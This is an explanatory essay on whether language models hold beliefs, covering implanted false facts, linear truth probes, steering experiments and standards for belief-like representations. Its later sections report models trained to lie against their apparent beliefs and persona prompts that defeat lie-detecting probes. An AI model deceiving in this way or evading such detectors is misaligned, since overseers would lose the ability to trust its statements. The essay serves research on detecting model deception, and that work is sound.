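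The researchers used a language model to judge the answers and left out those it found unclear, which can make a fact seem more deeply implanted than it is. If 50 answers out of 100 followed the false fact, 10 followed the truth and 40 were unclear, the reported rate would be 83%, although only half the answers used the fact. Models from the Claude family also wrote many of the documents and the convincing prompts, argued against the implanted facts and judged the results, so a quirk they shared could affect several stages.

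The choice of facts matters most for the after-cutoff class. The researchers took surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted the claim that they had not happened. The original model already found many of these claims plausible, so its agreement after training shows less than agreement with a false claim about gravity would. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell implanted falsehoods from truths in a smaller Llama model. The probes detected most of the implanted facts but missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five before-cutoff ones. The implanted facts that most resemble genuine knowledge are thus mainly those that conflicted least with what the model had already learned.

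Belief depth is also a measure of how closely an implanted fact resembles what the model learned in its original training, so it can show that the implanted fact is a belief only if the original knowledge consists of beliefs. Smith and colleagues make a related point about using implanted facts to create models that lie. To check whether the implanting worked, researchers need the same methods they would use to check whether an ordinary model believes something, and the same doubts about role-play and context apply.

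## Evidence from inside language models

Slocum and colleagues used probes to check whether implanted facts look like genuine knowledge in a model's activations. The check works only if a probe can detect what a model takes to be true, which is hard to establish. Researchers keep trying to establish it because any of a model's behaviour might be role-play, and because they can record every number the model computes on the way to an answer and change any of them to see what happens. If a model internally represented which statements are true and relied on this when it wrote, those representations would be candidates for its beliefs.

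### How to train a truth probe

The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, about half of them true, and label each one. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" gets a 1 and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" gets a 0.
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations for its last word at one layer. Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the earlier activations cannot reflect the whole statement.
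3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from those activations alone. It has no access to the text, and the model's own weights stay the same.
4. Test the probe on a subject that was not in its training set.

The simplest probes are linear. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels. We can think of w as a direction in the space of possible activations. The further along it a statement lies, the more confidently the probe classifies it as true.

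Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used 6,084 statements about six subjects, training nonlinear probes on five subjects and testing them on the sixth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and added a seventh set of statements about capitals. Their probes were right between 69% and 97% of the time, depending on the subject and the layer. The probes scored highest on the statements about capitals, which overlapped with the training statements about cities.

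A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices with help from an uncle who is always wrong. She can make excellent forecasts by reversing whatever he says, but he does not believe those forecasts or act on them.

### How steering tests what the model uses

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, researchers can steer it. They replace the activations h at some layer with

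h′ = h + αw

and let the model compute the remaining layers as usual. The number α sets how far they push, and its sign sets whether they push towards "true" or "false".

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true. They compared the probability of the answer "True" before and after altering the activations. If shifting the activations in the direction of "false" regularly makes the model answer wrongly, that direction has some influence on its answers. Researchers also need to try a shift of the same size in a random direction, because a large enough shift in any direction can disrupt a model.

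This experiment can't show whether the direction matters for anything except answering "True" or "False". Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test. Researchers tell a model that it is raining and that someone who doesn't want to get wet can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. They then push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, the representation was contributing to its advice.

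### Probes that could not handle "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's statements included hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the results for scientific facts at three layers:

| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
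| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |

A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so it would score about 19% on the negated facts at layer 52. The actual score of 37% is between that and the score of a probe that handled "not" correctly. The last column is more worrying, because those probes had trained on the original versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in general.

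They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a pattern that a record of truth ought to have, namely that a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. If p₊ is the probe's output for "The earth is flat" and p₋ its output for "The earth is not flat", training minimises

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

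The first part of the formula penalises the probe when its values for a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The second part stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe can also reduce the formula to zero by giving 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it, regardless of whether the statements about the earth are true.

Burns and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the two groups so that their averages matched. This didn't work on LLaMA 30b. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without "not" and 0.04 for those with it, although only about half of each group were true. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because a researcher can swap the labels of a probe that is usually wrong. Burns and colleagues had often reported accuracy above 80%, but on other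 datasets and mostly on models of a different design.

Better data would fix some of this. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it could fix everything, because researchers can label only statements that are already settled, and among those "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "found in textbooks". Consistency can't separate these properties either, since the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to 1. This confusion is especially awkward for language models, because we would expect an imitator to have a record of what people usually write. Including popular misconceptions in the data would help to distinguish truth from common belief, but other properties would still be hard to tell apart from truth.

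Despite these failures, LLaMA 30b may have had a record of truth in layers that weren't probed. Levinstein and Herrmann used only late layers, and one reader of their online summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, replied that the best probe for a later Llama model was at layer 22 of 80.

### Two directions for truth

Later probes, summarised in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), did better. Marks and Tegmark argue that sufficiently large models arrange true and false statements along a line, and that probes trained on one set of statements can work on others. But they also found cases where the direction separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

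Lennart Bürger and colleagues explain the difference by proposing two directions. On the general one, true statements are on the positive side whether or not they contain "not". On the other, the sides swap for negated statements. Suppose the positions are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Statement | General direction | Second direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
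| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two can do very well by using the sum, but it will then get both negated statements wrong. This would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes fell below chance. The extra training may have helped so little because it added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones.

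Friedman and Duede find the second direction unlike anything in human belief, especially if the model rarely uses it. But it may help the model evaluate negated statements. It tracks whether a statement would be true without the "not", and anyone evaluating "Paris is not in France" has to work out whether Paris is in France.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Since a probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet before we call it belief-like:

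| Standard | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Settled facts about geography and animals mostly come out true | True and false statements about them are thoroughly mixed |
| Coherence | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same value | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both come out true |
| Uniformity | The same direction separates true from false statements about cities and about plants | The directions for cities and plants are almost at right angles |
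| Use | Pushing "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false" makes the model call a $75 record player cheaper than a $50 one | The same push has no effect on its shopping advice |

All four criteria come in degrees. Accuracy applies only where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume that she is right about monetary policy. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and wrong. They chose truth because it is easier to check and because true beliefs explain why a model succeeds at its tasks.

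Coherence also requires the method to work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure how far a set of probabilities falls short of coherence by finding the closest set that obeys the rules of probability. If a probe gives "It will rain" 0.8 and "It will not rain" 0.4, the closest consistent pair is 0.7 and 0.3. The consistent pair is more accurate either way, since the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.20 to 0.18 if it rains and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it doesn't. Hess and Levine suggest that a large shortfall may mean that the model has no beliefs on the subject, or only that the probes have found something other than its beliefs.

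Uniformity is the least convincing requirement for belief, because nobody supposes that Ben's opinions about bridges and bagels must have the same form in his brain. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it mainly on practical grounds: a uniform representation would let researchers read a model's opinions on questions whose answers they don't know. They accept that a model might track truth in a piecemeal way and in some sense still have beliefs.

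### What the standards leave out

Coherence covers part of form-sensitivity. The Paris example resembles Madva's different-different condition, and the cup and dog examples resemble his same-similar condition. But his conditions concern how a state responds to new thoughts, including what conclusions it leads to. A model could therefore assign consistent values to separate sentences and still reason badly from "if A, then B".

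A model that uses a claim meets part of the requirement of inferential promiscuity. To recommend the umbrella, it has to combine a claim about umbrellas with information about the rain and the wish to stay dry. Stich would also want the claim to combine with information on many other subjects, and a few successful steering experiments would not show that it does.

None of the four directly tests whether a representation changes with the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein say that their coherence standard concerns a single time and puts no constraint on how beliefs change. They leave the matter open because philosophers disagree more about rules for changing one's mind than about consistency at a moment, and because the techniques were immature. For Gendler and Helton, this omits the most important thing about belief. Researchers could test it by reading a probe's output for "The bridge is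 open", adding a closure notice to the context, and reading it again. The output should fall after the notice but not after a passage about a library. (Li and colleagues made a similar comparison when they checked what undoes a steered answer.)

One line of research does measure how activations change with evidence, but it uses "belief state" in a technical sense. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves between hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on its state. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, define the belief state as the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. For example, a source might have two states, A, which emits the letter F 80% of the time, and B, which emits it 20% of the time, with a 10% chance of switching after each letter. If we start by giving each state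 a probability of 0.5 and then see an F, the probability that the source was in A when it emitted the letter is 0.8. After the possible switch, the probability that it is in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the belief state is 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B.

Balcells and colleagues gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such sources, 30 of which they had designed. Linear probes could recover the correct probabilities from the models' activations. The best R² for each source and model was between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. Probes did very badly when the researchers shuffled the probabilities. Replacing the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated set of probabilities made the models' predictions much worse, so the models were using that part.

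This is good evidence that something inside these models changes with new information roughly as probability theory requires, but it isn't evidence of belief in the sense that Gendler and Marley-Payne disagree about. The probabilities concern the source of a string of letters, and a short program can compute them too. The experiment doesn't show whether these probabilities combine with other information in the model, or whether the model takes any statement to be true.

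### Applying the four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. They trained linear probes on the models' main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across topics, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. They conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the basic role it plays.

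The result on use is the most important advance on the early probes, which Levinstein and Herrmann had tested only for accuracy. It also bears on Goldstein and Levinstein's doubt about whether models use their representations of truth. Moderate coherence is harder to interpret. People are only moderately coherent too, as Lewis's opinions about his town show, but we would also expect moderate coherence from a direction that tracks something close to truth, such as what most people say. Training a probe on varied subjects means looking for a direction that works for all of them, so finding one doesn't show that the model itself relies on a single record.

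### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede object that even a representation that met all four standards might not be a belief. It might instead be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls an acceptance, a state that treats a claim as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not the person believes it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Acceptances influence what people say, occur on many subjects and have to fit together, so Friedman and Duede think that many representations would meet the criteria for both. We tell the two apart in a person by changing the practical stakes and the setting and seeing what she still relies on. The lawyer who accepts her client's innocence in court might not lend the client money. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish acceptances from beliefs in this way.

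They also worry that researchers find whatever concepts they look for. In work on a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello, for example, the results depended heavily on whether the researchers classified the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

Friedman and Duede propose starting with behaviour instead and systematically varying the circumstances, including the prompt, the available tools, the length of the conversation and the training. They describe an experiment in which models gave a view on a question such as whether to ban single-use plastics and chose between disposable and reusable utensils. Both their stated views and their choices shifted after they read about the question or debated it. Friedman and Duede point out that we can report this finding without saying that the models believe anything. This helps someone deciding whether to trust a model,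 but it doesn't help us tell whether the model has beliefs.

It is also hard to distinguish belief from imitation by behaviour alone. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that everything in a prompt can influence the answer, so no wording lets a researcher learn what the model "really" thinks independently of the conversation. A model imitating a person who believes something would also imitate how that person responds when the stakes rise. Internal evidence would help if it showed that the state underlying the imitated person's words differed from the one underlying what the model relied on elsewhere.

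Models can keep a character's view apart from the facts. In an example from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup is. A model that speaks as the character is a harder case. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight existing probes would still flag falsehoods in 8,916 responses from three models playing people who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed, especially when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers given under the same persona. Either the probes were detecting something other than truth, or playing the character had changed what the model treated as true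 for that conversation.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found a similar weakness in 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they apparently believed. Cooney checked the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and confirmed that they carried over to new tasks. On ordinary prompted lies, across 31 models, all four of his detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two kinds of probe and a detector based on word probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this was partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

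Asking a model whether it lied can work about as well as more elaborate methods of detecting lies. Researchers at Anthropic had models judge whether their own statements were truthful. Using these judgements to pick out the lie from a pair of statements, one false and one truthful, would succeed about 82% of the time. The best technique the researchers tried raised this to 88%.

Friedman and Duede do not reject internal methods altogether. They use an example from neuroscience to show how the two approaches can work together. Some fish use a weak electric field to find their way in the dark. Researchers had studied their brains with signals that covered the whole body, but watching the fish hunt showed that prey produced much narrower signals. When the researchers switched to narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

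Researchers could run a similar experiment to test whether a language model can accept a claim without believing it. They could give the model a case file with strong evidence of guilt and ask it to write the defence lawyer's closing speech, then ask it whether the client should get a job handling cash. They would record a probe's output for "The client is guilty" throughout. If the output stayed high during the speech, and lowering it changed the advice about the job but not the speech, the model would be treating the client's innocence as the lawyer does. The researchers would first need a probe that still worked when a model was playing a part. Many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested did not.
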